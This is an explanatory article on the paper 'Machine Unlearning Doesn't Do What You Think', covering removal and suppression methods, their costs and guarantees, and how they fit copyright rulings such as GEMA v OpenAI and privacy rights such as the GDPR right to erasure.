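# "Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think": a critique of unlearning as a tool for copyright, privacy and AI safety

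## What machine unlearning is and what the paper argues

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), argues that machine unlearning cannot, on its own, make a generative AI model comply with copyright law, privacy law or safety policy. Machine unlearning is a loose family of methods that target specific information in a trained model, such as one person's data or a copyrighted character. Removal methods take away the effect that chosen training data had on the model. Suppression methods make the model, or the product around it, less likely to output certain content, without removing what the model learned. People who call for unlearning often want both, and much of the paper's argument rests on the fact that doing one does not accomplish the other.

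The 37 authors are machine learning researchers and lawyers from Google, Microsoft, several universities and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington. Early conversations with the organisers of GenLaw DC, a workshop on evaluating generative AI systems, helped start the collaboration. The first version, *Relearning what success means for machine unlearning*, went to a workshop of ICML 2024, a large machine learning conference. In it, Cooper, Choquette Choo and colleagues proposed breaking the problem down by what a model should forget. A much longer version followed on 9 December 2024 and described four "mismatches" between what people want from unlearning and what its methods do. The revision of 31 October 2025 lists five. NeurIPS, another leading conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation in its track for position papers, which argue for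 a view rather than report new experiments.

### Why a model is not a database

A generative model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Before training, the parameters are set to random values. The developer then feeds in a small batch of examples, measures how badly the model predicts them, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps with new batches many times. Each example slightly affects a great many parameters, and no parameter corresponds to a single example.

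In a database, Susan's phone number is in a row that someone can find and delete. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain why a neural network has no such row. Nobody has an efficient way to measure how a single example changed the parameters. Even with that measurement, subtracting the example's own contribution would not be enough, because every later update started from parameters that the example had already changed. Developers also draw the training batches at random, so two runs on identical data end at different parameters, and comparing two models does not reveal which of them saw Susan's number.

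Unlike a trained model, the training dataset behaves like a database, so a developer can find a record and delete it before training starts. Cooper and colleagues use "removal" to mean, roughly, replacing the old model with one trained without the record, rather than taking anything out of the old model.

### From removal to suppression

*A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits the idea to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang. In their method, the algorithm learns only from sums computed over the data, so a record can be removed by subtracting its terms from the sums and updating the model. But according to Bourtoule and colleagues, the kind of learning this requires has no efficient version for deep neural networks.

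The idea became a research field because of the right to erasure in the European Union's data protection regulation, which lawmakers passed in 2016 and which took effect in 2018. If a company has to delete a person's record, it may also have to do something about the model that learned from it. At the time, these models were mainly classifiers, which output a label or a score, and unlearning meant only removing data that had gone into them.

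With the rise of generative models, attention shifted to the text and images they produce. People now wanted unlearning to stop a chatbot from reciting a phone number, an image generator from drawing Spiderman, or either from helping with a weapon. The literature grew as these goals expanded. Cooper and colleagues searched arXiv, the server where most of the field posts its papers, and found 810 papers on unlearning up to 4 December 2024. More than half of them, 428, date from 2024. Only 106 mention the European regulation or the "right to be forgotten" in their abstracts. This is a lower bound because the search did not cover the full texts, but it is consistent with a field that has moved some way from its original purpose.

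Most unlearning methods for generative models now do suppression. Cooper and colleagues doubt that the name still fits: these methods arguably have more in common with alignment techniques, the further training by which developers steer a model's behaviour. (In 2026 *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term, proposed keeping "machine unlearning" for removal only.)

### The methods, their guarantees and their costs

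**Retraining from scratch** is the usual standard for removal. The developer deletes the forget set (the exact training examples whose effect should be removed) from the dataset and trains a new model on the rest. This guarantees that the forget set has not influenced the new model's parameters, because it was not used to train it.

Let D be the training data, F the forget set and A the training procedure. Retraining without the forget set produces A(D without F), which is a distribution of possible models because training is partly random. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines exact unlearning as a procedure whose results follow this distribution. Matching a retrained model's answers on a list of test prompts is not enough to meet the definition.

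Retraining is expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, out of about $5 billion spent on research computing. Retraining one of those models would have cost less than $500 million, because that figure covers more than one model and a company that retrains can skip most of the other $4.5 billion, which went on things like experiments and synthetic data. But deletion requests keep coming, and each batch would require another run. Training costs are also rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

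*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that fully retraining a large language model is generally infeasible, partly because of the amount of data and partly because outside auditors cannot access proprietary datasets. It concludes that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models. Researchers therefore usually have to judge removal from the models people worry about most without a retrained model to compare them with.

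**Structural removal**, which researchers often call exact unlearning, keeps the guarantee and reduces the amount of retraining. The best-known version, from Bourtoule and colleagues, splits the training data among separate models. Suppose a company divides 100,000 photographs into 20 parts of 5,000 and trains one model on each part. The 20 models vote on how to classify a new picture. If a customer asks the company to delete a photograph in part 7, the company retrains only the seventh model, using the remaining 4,999 photographs, because the other 19 models weren't trained on the deleted one.

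The company can reduce retraining further by dividing each part into 50 slices of 100 photographs. It adds the slices to the training one after another and stores a copy of the parameters before each new slice. If the customer's photograph is in slice 40, the company goes back to the copy from just before that slice and resumes training without the photograph.

With 20 parts and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues processed 8 deletion requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as by full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. The gains were well short of 20-fold because several requests usually affect several parts. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images, processing 39 requests was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model was trained on too little data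 to learn a difficult task well. Starting with models already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

That result is a bad sign for language models, whose strength comes from training on enormous datasets. Cooper and colleagues give two further reasons why structural removal has made little progress with them. A developer must set it up before training, so it can't be applied to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3. It also remains very expensive at that scale.

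A later experiment avoids the size problem, though not the other two. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) keeps a single model and logs which examples went into each training step, with which random seed and learning rate. When a deletion request comes in, the system returns to the last copy saved before any of the requested examples appeared and replays the log with those examples blanked out. On Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, the replay after a random 5% deletion matched a separately run reference bit for bit in all 2,775,208,960 parameters. The experiments used a single graphics processor and continued the training of existing models, so they were quite different from a frontier training run. The method also requires keeping the log from the start of training.

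The savings also depend on where the examples to be deleted appear in training. If 99 of them are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the first appears on average after one hundredth of the run, so the system has to replay nearly everything. Abdullah X says the results do not show that deletion takes little compute.

In **approximate removal**, the developer changes the existing model's parameters so that it resembles a retrained one, and a mathematical proof limits how far the two can differ. Chuan Guo and colleagues introduced one version, certified removal, in 2020. It expresses the limit as a small number ε. For any set of possible models, the probability that the procedure produces a model in that set is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, and vice versa. With ε at 0.1, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 11%, so someone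 examining the finished model can hardly tell whether the developer removed the forget set or never used it.

This guarantee is probabilistic and holds only under the proof's assumptions, which practical systems do not always meet. Cooper and colleagues point out that when those assumptions fail, the method may still work reasonably well, but the guarantee may no longer apply. They consider approximate removal, too, very expensive at the scale of generative AI. Most methods of this kind were developed for older, simpler models.

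**Further training to suppress outputs** is where most of the current work is. The developer keeps the model and trains it a bit more, this time against the unwanted content. In the usual set-up the extra training minimises a sum of two terms. One falls as the model gets worse on the content to forget, and the other rises if the model gets worse on everything else. Xu and colleagues compare the main variants:

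- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. It changes the parameters so as to increase the error on the forget examples. It is simple, but it can damage the model's ability to write in general.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. The less likely the model is to produce a forget example, compared with the original model, the less weight that example gets in further updates.
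- Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal signals. When the input concerns the unwanted subject, the extra training pushes those signals towards a fixed random pattern. On other inputs it holds them close to what they were.

The balance between the two terms matters as much as the choice of variant. In tests of NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, giving more weight to preservation improved both forgetting and the model's general usefulness up to a point, after which forgetting got worse again.

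These methods require far less computation than retraining and work on a model that already exists, but they don't guarantee that the model could never produce the content. Researchers do not quite agree on how to classify them. *SoK* (2025), an overview of unlearning for language models, says that gradient ascent and NPO aim to remove knowledge, while RMU controls behaviour and leaves internal traces. Cooper and colleagues classify all further training of this kind as suppression, whatever its aim, because the model was trained on the data and there is no guarantee that the effect is gone. Their classification seems more useful for legal purposes, since a regulator who asks whether the data is gone will not learn much from the developer's aim.

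**Output filters** check what the model writes and block unwanted content before the user sees it, without changing the model. If someone asks for the molecular formula of the smallpox virus, the model may well write it out, but the filter withholds the answer. Developers can also screen the user's request before it reaches the model, or add an instruction to every conversation that tells the model to avoid a subject.

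A filter needs no retraining, but it offers no assurance about what the model contains. It also blocks some acceptable content and misses some content it should block, particularly when the filter is itself a machine learning model. It protects only the product it is part of. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, doesn't include the developer's filter, so whoever runs the model would have to build their own.

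### What there is to forget

All of this leaves open what the "something" in "forget something" is. Cooper and colleagues distinguish three targets.

Observed information is what literally appears in the training data. If the dataset contains the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", both the sentence and the number by itself are observed information.

Latent information does not appear in the training data, but the model can derive it from patterns it learned there. In the paper's example, a model might be trained on one sentence about Carlos going to Susan's house for a birthday party this Thursday and another about Susan living in Philadelphia. The model can then infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although this could be wrong, since he might join by video call. Neither sentence states that Carlos will be in Philadelphia, so there is no record of it to delete.

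Higher-order concepts are large combinations of observed and latent information that show up as knowledge, abstractions or skills. Examples include "Spiderman", "justice", Cubism and the ability to reason mathematically. The paper acknowledges that the boundary between simple deductions and complex concepts is somewhat arbitrary, because one shades into the other, and it does not try to draw a line.

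Retraining and structural removal work from a list of training examples, so they apply directly only to observed information. Deleting examples may also weaken a concept, but generally nobody can identify every example the concept came from. Suppression doesn't need such a list, so a developer can use it on latent information or on a whole concept such as "Spiderman", with varying success.

### The mismatches

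The version of December 2024 sets out its four mismatches as follows:

1. Suppressing a model's outputs is no substitute for removing observed information.
2. Removing observed information does not guarantee that the model will stop producing outputs like it.
3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs.
4. A model is not the same thing as the uses to which people put its outputs.

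## Copyright: removing a character's images from the training data

CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. Its training data contains no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but the model can still draw Mickey Mouse because people photograph him at places like Disney World and release their photographs under a free licence. Cooper and colleagues print a picture the model generated from the prompt "Mickey Mouse" and think the picture could count as too similar to the original.

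The CommonCanvas example illustrates the second mismatch, that removing training data does not guarantee that a model won't produce similar outputs. CommonCanvas is a good test case because retraining from scratch without the unlicensed images would produce a model much like it. However, its training data still included other people's photographs of Mickey, so the example doesn't show that a model can produce a famous character that is absent from its training data. Disney's own images are far fewer than the images that show Mickey, so removing only Disney's leaves many others.

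### What the law protects

US copyright law protects original expression, such as a particular drawing or paragraph, but not the ideas or facts in it. Anyone may draw a cartoon mouse, but not one that copies the expression in Disney's. A picture can infringe without matching any original, because courts ask whether it is "substantially similar" in its expression. The common tests for this are subjective, and nobody has found a formula that applies across works and genres. Copying a colour scheme, for example, may be a problem with some works but not others.

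Some copying is also lawful as fair use, a defence that depends on the facts of each case, including the purpose of the new use and its effect on the market for the original. In the closest precedents that Cooper and colleagues found, courts accepted internal copies made while producing something new. An output that closely resembles the original is less likely to qualify as fair use, unless it parodies or comments on the original.

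Unlearning is awkward to use for copyright because a developer has to choose which training examples to delete before a judge looks at an output and decides whether it is too similar to a copyrighted work.

### Drawing up the forget set

If a studio asks a developer to remove Spiderman, the developer could delete every copyrighted image of him it can find and retrain, but the data would still include images of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. It could instead delete everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might well work, but it would wreck the image generator.

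There is no obvious place to stop between these two. Cooper and colleagues point out that this also weakens retraining as a standard for judging other methods. Someone must first decide what the retrained model should leave out, and two researchers who decide differently will judge methods by different standards.

Even a narrow deletion may prevent lawful parodies along with infringing copies. None of the unlearning methods can distinguish the two. The difference often depends on what the user will do with the picture, which the system usually cannot determine.

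An output filter avoids having to choose which training examples to remove, but it has to recognise Spiderman to block him, and it probably learned to do that from pictures of him. A company that removed every trace of him from its image model would still need information about him elsewhere in the product. The filter would probably also block some parodies and other superheroes in similar colours.

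### Deleting text and retraining

CommonCanvas shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) measured its frequency for text. All seven authors also co-wrote the critique.

Liu and colleagues trained several language models of the GPT-2 type, an older OpenAI design, on 33.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web pages. The largest had 2.8 billion parameters. For every training document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 documents. They then deleted those 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

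When only exact matches were deleted from the training data, the new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. The strictest filter tested deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of those sequences, and the model trained on the remaining data completed only about 1%.

Liu and colleagues found several reasons why sequences survived:

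- **Near-duplicates.** One survivor is a line from the website AncientFaces about the family history of the surname Mienert-Barth. The site uses the same line for other surnames, so the model could learn the template from those. The researchers searched the training data for a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates of every one.
- **Shorter overlaps.** A page that quotes 30 of the 50 tokens is not an exact match, so it stays in the data.
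- **Predictable patterns.** A model that has learned to count in Roman numerals can continue a sequence of them that it has never seen.

As the filters became stricter, the texts that models could still produce were less often meaningful ones, such as famous quotations, and more often patterns like the Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of "creative generalization", their term for a model producing the text without a near copy or a pattern to work from.

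The 40% figure supports treating the mismatch as a practical warning. The obvious way to carry out a request to remove a text is to delete exact matches. This removed only 0.05% of the training data and didn't work very well. But it failed because versions of the text were still in the data, so the problem was the forget set rather than retraining.

The 1% figure is harder to reconcile with the mismatch. Removing the near copies also eliminated almost all the completions, and rights holders are unlikely to sue over remaining ones such as Roman numerals. The strictest filter discarded about 31% of the training data, which resembles the over-broad Spiderman deletion, but it was removing traces of more than 150,000 sequences at once, or about 7.6 million tokens. Removing a single novel would presumably discard far less. Even with the full list of sequences, a filter that looked for ten consecutive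 tokens rather than five discarded less than 2% of the data. Careful removal therefore looks more workable for word-for-word copying than the Spiderman example suggests.

That is less reassuring when the goal is to remove a character, because the experiment counted only exact completions, and two drawings of a mouse have no consecutive tokens to compare. Even for text, a close paraphrase would have counted as a successful removal, though a court might find it infringing.

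Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately get around such filters. They took recent texts that the models had almost certainly not seen and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, for example by replacing many of the tokens with random ones. They then trained existing models a little further on only the garbled versions. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce one of the texts exactly after training on versions with about half the tokens replaced. A model can therefore learn a text from a dataset that passes a check for overlap with that text.

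Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-match test on a newer model and about six times as much data. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model, on 210 billion tokens after removing every exact copy of 1,000 sequences that the original had memorised. The new model completed 74.4% of them, although a supplement to the paper says only "above 60%". Many of the memorised texts were software licences and website boilerplate, which circulate in many slightly different versions, and this probably helps explain the high figure. They did not try stricter filters, so their result supports the 40% figure but leaves the 1% figure untested on a newer model.

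### A retrained model as evidence

Retraining might also seem useful in court. A plaintiff has to prove copying, and a defendant who created a similar work independently has not infringed. An AI company could therefore train a second model without the plaintiff's work. If that model still produces something similar, the company could argue that the plaintiff's work was not the cause.

Cooper and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect". The second model may have learned from other copies of the work or from works based on it, as CommonCanvas learned from holiday photographs. Under this test, a company could have said, misleadingly, that about 40% of the sequences deleted in Liu and colleagues' study made no difference, even though near-duplicates in the data are an obvious explanation for the result.

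Conversely, a plaintiff could argue that the work must have been the cause because the second model doesn't produce anything similar. Cooper and colleagues find this somewhat more convincing but still flawed, because even two models trained on the same data can give quite different outputs for the same prompt. Training many models with and without the work would help separate its effect from chance, but it would be very expensive, and someone would still have to judge which outputs were too similar.

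### Untraining and unlearning

One reply is that the mismatch comes from treating two different tasks as one. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose using "untraining" for removing the effect of the particular examples in the forget set, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. Eleni Triantafillou, the paper's lead author, also co-wrote the critique.

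Untraining and unlearning have different reference models. Untraining should produce a model like A(D without F), the result of retraining on the training data D without the forget set F. Unlearning should produce a model like A(D without F*), where F* is all the examples in D that show the concept. F may be only a small sample of F*. If F contains every example of the concept, the two tasks are the same.

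A model can still do well on a deleted example after perfect untraining. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set contains a star and two circles. After untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly because it learned from plenty of other circles, but it gets the star wrong because there were few other stars. After unlearning, it gets all circles and stars wrong.

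On this view, nothing went wrong with CommonCanvas. Leaving Disney's drawings out of the training data achieves untraining, but a studio that wants the model to stop generating Mickey Mouse is asking for unlearning. The distinction also helps explain why, in experiments that Triantafillou and colleagues cite, algorithms built for untraining failed badly at removing corrupted data when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples.

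This definition mostly restates the mismatch more precisely. The difficulty with Spiderman was deciding which examples belong in F*, and the definition takes F* as given. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that F* may be impossible to specify in practice. They also say that some general capabilities, such as detecting edges in an image, come from so many different examples that there may be no natural set to remove, and they leave those capabilities outside their definition. Spiderman is an easier case than edge detection, since someone could in principle label every picture of him, including costumes. But the law also covers figures that are too similar to him, and a court has to decide which ones those are.

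The reply adds, however, that an unlearning algorithm might generalise from a few pictures of Spiderman to all the rest, just as a model learns a concept from a limited number of examples. The developer would then need the full list only to check the result. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open how many examples this would take.

### Do the parameters contain copies?

Cooper and colleagues chose not to address whether a model's parameters are copies of the works it was trained on. Courts have since begun to rule on this, and their decisions affect whether removal is necessary.

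In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics by nine German authors, brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific training data and only reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court disagreed and held that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself an act of reproduction, as Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. The exception for text and data mining covered copying to create the training data, but not memorisation in the model. According to the law firm CMS, this applied even though the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters, because the model could still produce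 them in recognisable form. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The ruling was under appeal as of August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

The same court went further in July 2026, in a case about six songs and the music generator Suno. The court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs "as parameters or other data structures" inside the model and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter, reports in *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also lose some detail when they encode a picture or a song.

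GEMA won orders against storing the songs as well as outputting them. These orders seem to require removal, because an output filter would leave the songs in the model's parameters. A company would have to retrain without them, get a licence or stop offering the model in Germany. This counts against Cooper and colleagues' suggestion that in many cases output suppression seems to be what interested parties really care about.

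But the court treated what the model produced as evidence of what it stored. In the Suno case, it found that training infringes if the model reproduces the works in response to "relatively simple prompts", according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Enforcing the OpenAI order will also require proving specific prompts, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* notes. A company might therefore argue that suppression was enough if simple prompts no longer produced the lyrics. Retraining, however, might not be enough if the company deleted only exact copies, because the new model might still reproduce lyrics it had learned from slightly different versions.

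Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and lost its copyright claim in the High Court in London in 2025. The Freelance says that the Munich court "directly contradicted" that ruling when it found that a model copies the works it memorises. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but the appeal will leave some questions open, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If the High Court's view stands, there may be no copy in the model for a developer to remove, and suppressing infringing outputs would matter more.

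US courts had not treated the models themselves as derivative works when Cooper and colleagues reviewed the cases in 2025. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training a legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. If the training itself infringes copyright, unlearning cannot prevent the infringement, because it happens afterwards, although it might still affect the remedy. US courts can order the destruction of infringing material, and a company facing such an order would probably rather retrain.

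An adviser to the European Union's highest court has said that Google could be liable when responses from its Gemini model infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That liability would arise from the model's outputs, so a developer could avoid it by effectively suppressing infringing responses, even if information about the copyrighted work remains in the parameters.

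### Testing against one legal regime

The same output filter could therefore be adequate in London but not in Munich. Cooper and colleagues advise researchers to test a specific technique against a specific legal regime, and to learn what that regime forbids before claiming that the technique helps anyone comply.

In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) tried this for EU copyright law. They trained Llama 3.2 models further on translations of historical Dutch literature, then used NPO, one of the suppression methods described earlier, to make the models forget those texts. Another language model compared the outputs with the originals on features such as plot, characters and narrative voice, and assessed whether exceptions such as parody or quotation might apply.

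NPO substantially reduced the similarity but left detectable traces of style, which a test for word-for-word copying could have missed. Some of the remaining similarity may not come from the books, because the models already showed some before training on them. Scharrenberg and Sun also say that legal experts still need to check how well the scores match findings of infringement. A US version would need a different test, since fair use depends partly on the market for the original, which comparing two texts does not measure.

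## Privacy: deleting one person's data from a trained model

In privacy law, the request to forget comes from the person the data describes. Suppose Susan, whose phone number appeared in the training data in an earlier example, asks a company that runs a chatbot and an image generator to delete all her data. She never agreed to the company using it.

### The duty to delete

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Susan a right to erasure if, for example, she withdraws her consent, the company no longer needs the data, or the company processed it unlawfully. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complicated. It may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, or if deletion would interfere with freedom of expression, some public interests or certain research.

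In California, a business has 45 days to respond to a deletion request and can extend this once by another 45. Cooper and colleagues give these limits in "business days", but the statute uses "days" and the regulations under it specify calendar days, so the first deadline is about two and a half weeks earlier than they state. The Californian right is narrower than the European one. It covers only information the business collected from Susan herself, so it probably would not cover a photograph scraped from a friend's website.

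These deadlines leave enough time to delete a row from a database, but not to retrain a large model for every request. Google alone received 3.2 million deletion requests between 2014 and 2019, according to *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding et al., 2026).

Cooper and colleagues describe it as very much up for debate whether Article 17 covers the trained model as well as the dataset, though papers on unlearning commonly assume that it does. They think that reading the article to require erasing a whole model at one person's request would probably be too broad, since the model also learned from thousands of other people. Unlearning appeals largely because it seems to offer an option between destroying the model and leaving it alone.

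### Finding Susan in the training data

The company first has to find Susan's data. Cooper and colleagues point out that deletion laws tend to have a concrete scope, such as everything attached to a user account, but developers rarely organise training data by person. The company could search for her photographs by running face recognition over the whole dataset, but this would be expensive, miss some pictures, and require analysing everybody else's face too.

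Even if the company could find every example that involves Susan, it would still have to decide which ones belong in the forget set. It could delete only the pictures that show her alone, but the model would still learn her face from family photographs. Deleting those too would remove pictures of relatives who may have been happy to share them. The company would also have to decide what to do with photographs in which she walks past in the background. Text raises the same problem, since the sentence about Carlos going to Susan's house is about both of them. Approximate removal doesn't avoid the problem, because it needs the same list of examples.

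This seems less serious than the Spiderman case, though. A private person appears in so little of the data that the company could choose the broadest option and the model would hardly get worse. For most people, the harder part is probably finding their data. A politician or film star would be closer to the Spiderman case.

### Hiding the data instead of deleting it

Suppression takes far less computing time than training a model from scratch. *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, cites an experiment that aimed to make a seven-billion-parameter model forget the Harry Potter books. It took about one hour on a graphics processor (GPU), compared with 184,000 GPU hours for the original training.

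The first mismatch is that suppressing outputs does not replace removing training data. Susan's complaint is that the company used her data without consent. Even if the chatbot no longer talks about her, it still runs on parameters that her data helped set. Cooper and colleagues say that suppression might not be a relevant remedy for this kind of complaint. Removal alone might be enough, even if the model can still infer things about Susan, as long as those inferences rest on data that other people agreed to share. Hutson and colleagues go further and call structural or certified removal mandatory where the goal is strict compliance.

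If Susan's complaint were that strangers can get her phone number from the chatbot, suppressing the number in the chatbot's outputs would address it more directly than removing it from the training data. Removal might not solve the problem, since a retrained model can sometimes complete text that its developer deleted.

Hiding information has some legal support. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute between Google and CNIL, the French data protection authority, over how widely Google had to remove links from the results of searches for a person's name. The court held that EU law required Google to do this only on the versions of its search engine for the member states, with measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people there from reaching the links. Cooper and colleagues think that output suppression most closely resembles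 this notion of the right to be forgotten. The court also accepted imperfect measures, which helps developers.

The ruling is decent evidence that hiding data can satisfy a request to a search engine, but much weaker evidence that it satisfies a request to a company that holds the data itself. The judges were deciding where Google had to hide links, and nobody had asked them whether Google must delete the underlying pages, which belonged to other websites. An AI company, by contrast, has copied Susan's data into its own dataset.

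Hiding can also conflict with deletion. To block Susan's phone number, the company may have to keep the number she asked it to delete. Cooper and colleagues mention a similar case at Facebook, which tried to stop the spread of intimate images by asking the people in them to upload the images to a separate Facebook tool. A company could instead store a hash, a scrambled code computed from the number. But there are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so anyone who obtained a plain hash could find the number by hashing every possible one until the codes matched.

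Removal has privacy risks of its own. According to Hutson and colleagues, someone who kept the old version of a model may be able to work out whose data the company deleted by comparing it with the new version. Adding random noise during removal protects against this. They also note that deletion does not reach copies, so if another company has already used the old model to train a smaller one, the deleted data may still influence that smaller model.

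### What a retrained model can still infer

Suppose the company finds all of Susan's data, deletes it and retrains the model from scratch, as she asked. Cooper and colleagues use a case like hers to illustrate the third mismatch, which is that a model is not equivalent to its outputs.

The training data still includes health information about people who share traits with Susan, such as age, neighbourhood and occupation. A user who knows these details about Susan can enter them in a prompt and ask about her health. The model uses them, along with the patterns it learned from the other people, to produce an answer. Although the model wasn't trained on her data, the answer may reveal something sensitive about her, and it may violate her privacy even if it is wrong.

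Triantafillou and colleagues use a measure from earlier work on memorisation that helps explain what retraining achieved here. The score for a training example is the probability that a model trained on it gets it right, minus the probability for a model trained without it. If 90% of models trained on the sentence with Susan's phone number can complete it, and almost no models trained without it can, the score is about 0.9. A fact that the model could guess from similar people scores close to zero. Unusual examples tend to score highest. Retraining therefore protects Susan best where her data is unlike anyone else's, and does little to protect facts that are predictable from her circumstances.

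It is debatable whether this counts as a failure of unlearning. A doctor who had never seen Susan's records could make the same guess from the same details. Preventing the guess through deletion would mean removing the data of people who never asked for that, which Susan has no right to demand. But the example shows that retraining the model without her data doesn't allow a company to promise Susan that the model won't output anything about her health.

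The law may still give Susan a claim. California's privacy regulators treat inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone. Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish two situations. If the company has generated and stored an inference about her, she may expect the company to delete it. If the model could produce the inference only when a user supplies enough details, there is no record to delete, and suppression is more suitable.

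### Testing whether the data is gone

The third mismatch also affects how researchers measure success. They usually prompt the model and check whether the unwanted information appears in the output. This test can mislead, because a model may not output information it learned, and a model retrained without that information may still generate it.

The formal test of removal compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. It takes the ε limit from certified removal and adds a second number, δ, which allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails. For every property a model could have, two conditions must hold:

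- P(unlearned model has it) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model has it) + δ
- P(retrained model has it) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model has it) + δ

Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, and let the property be that the model answers "Philadelphia" when someone asks where Susan lives. Suppose 30% of retrained models do this because of what they learned from other sources. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the first condition allows at most 1.105 × 30%, or about 33%, of unlearned models to give that answer. The second requires at least 30% ÷ 1.105, or about 27%. (With δ this small, it makes no visible difference to either figure.)

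So a method that makes every model refuse to answer fails the test, because 0% is well below 27%. Susan might prefer the refusal, but the test measures whether her data still has an effect, not whether the result is good for her.

The δ matters more for things that retrained models never do. If no retrained model would recite Susan's phone number, at most one in 100,000 runs of the unlearning procedure may produce a model that does.

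Nobody could check this directly on a large model. Just estimating a proportion near 30% to within two percentage points would take about 2,000 retrained models and as many unlearned ones. The assurance therefore has to come from a mathematical proof, and the available proofs mostly cover simpler models.

Yoon and colleagues' *Position*, the 2026 paper on the overuse of the term, would reserve "machine unlearning" for exact or approximate likeness to a retrained model, with (ε, δ)-closeness as one accepted way to measure it. They would call other methods by names such as suppression, editing or refusal. Part of their reason is that popular benchmarks reward quite different things:

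| Benchmark | What it tests | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Yes, in how probable each model finds right and wrong answers |
| MUSE | Memorised text and facts, and privacy leakage | For privacy leakage; the memorisation scores simply count lower as better |
| RWKU | Real-world knowledge | No |
| WMDP | Questions on hazardous subjects | No |

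Even papers that use TOFU often skip its comparison with a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues point to later papers that instead counted a method as successful if the model stopped giving the original answers. A company could score very well on that test by training its chatbot to say "I don't know" whenever Susan's name comes up.

They consider the objection that many products only need the model not to answer. They agree that this is often enough, but say researchers should then call it non-disclosure. To the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model, they reply that researchers can use a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or the last copy saved before the data entered training, if they say what it stands in for. The narrower term seems right for privacy at least, because a regulator who reads that a company has "unlearned" Susan's data will probably assume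 that the data no longer affects the model. It wouldn't help anyone decide about the family photographs, however, because the test assumes that the forget set has already been chosen.

### How European regulators treat trained models

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, addressed when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", and they decide case by case. European regulators have so far used neither the (ε, δ) test nor a simple rule that the developer must retrain.

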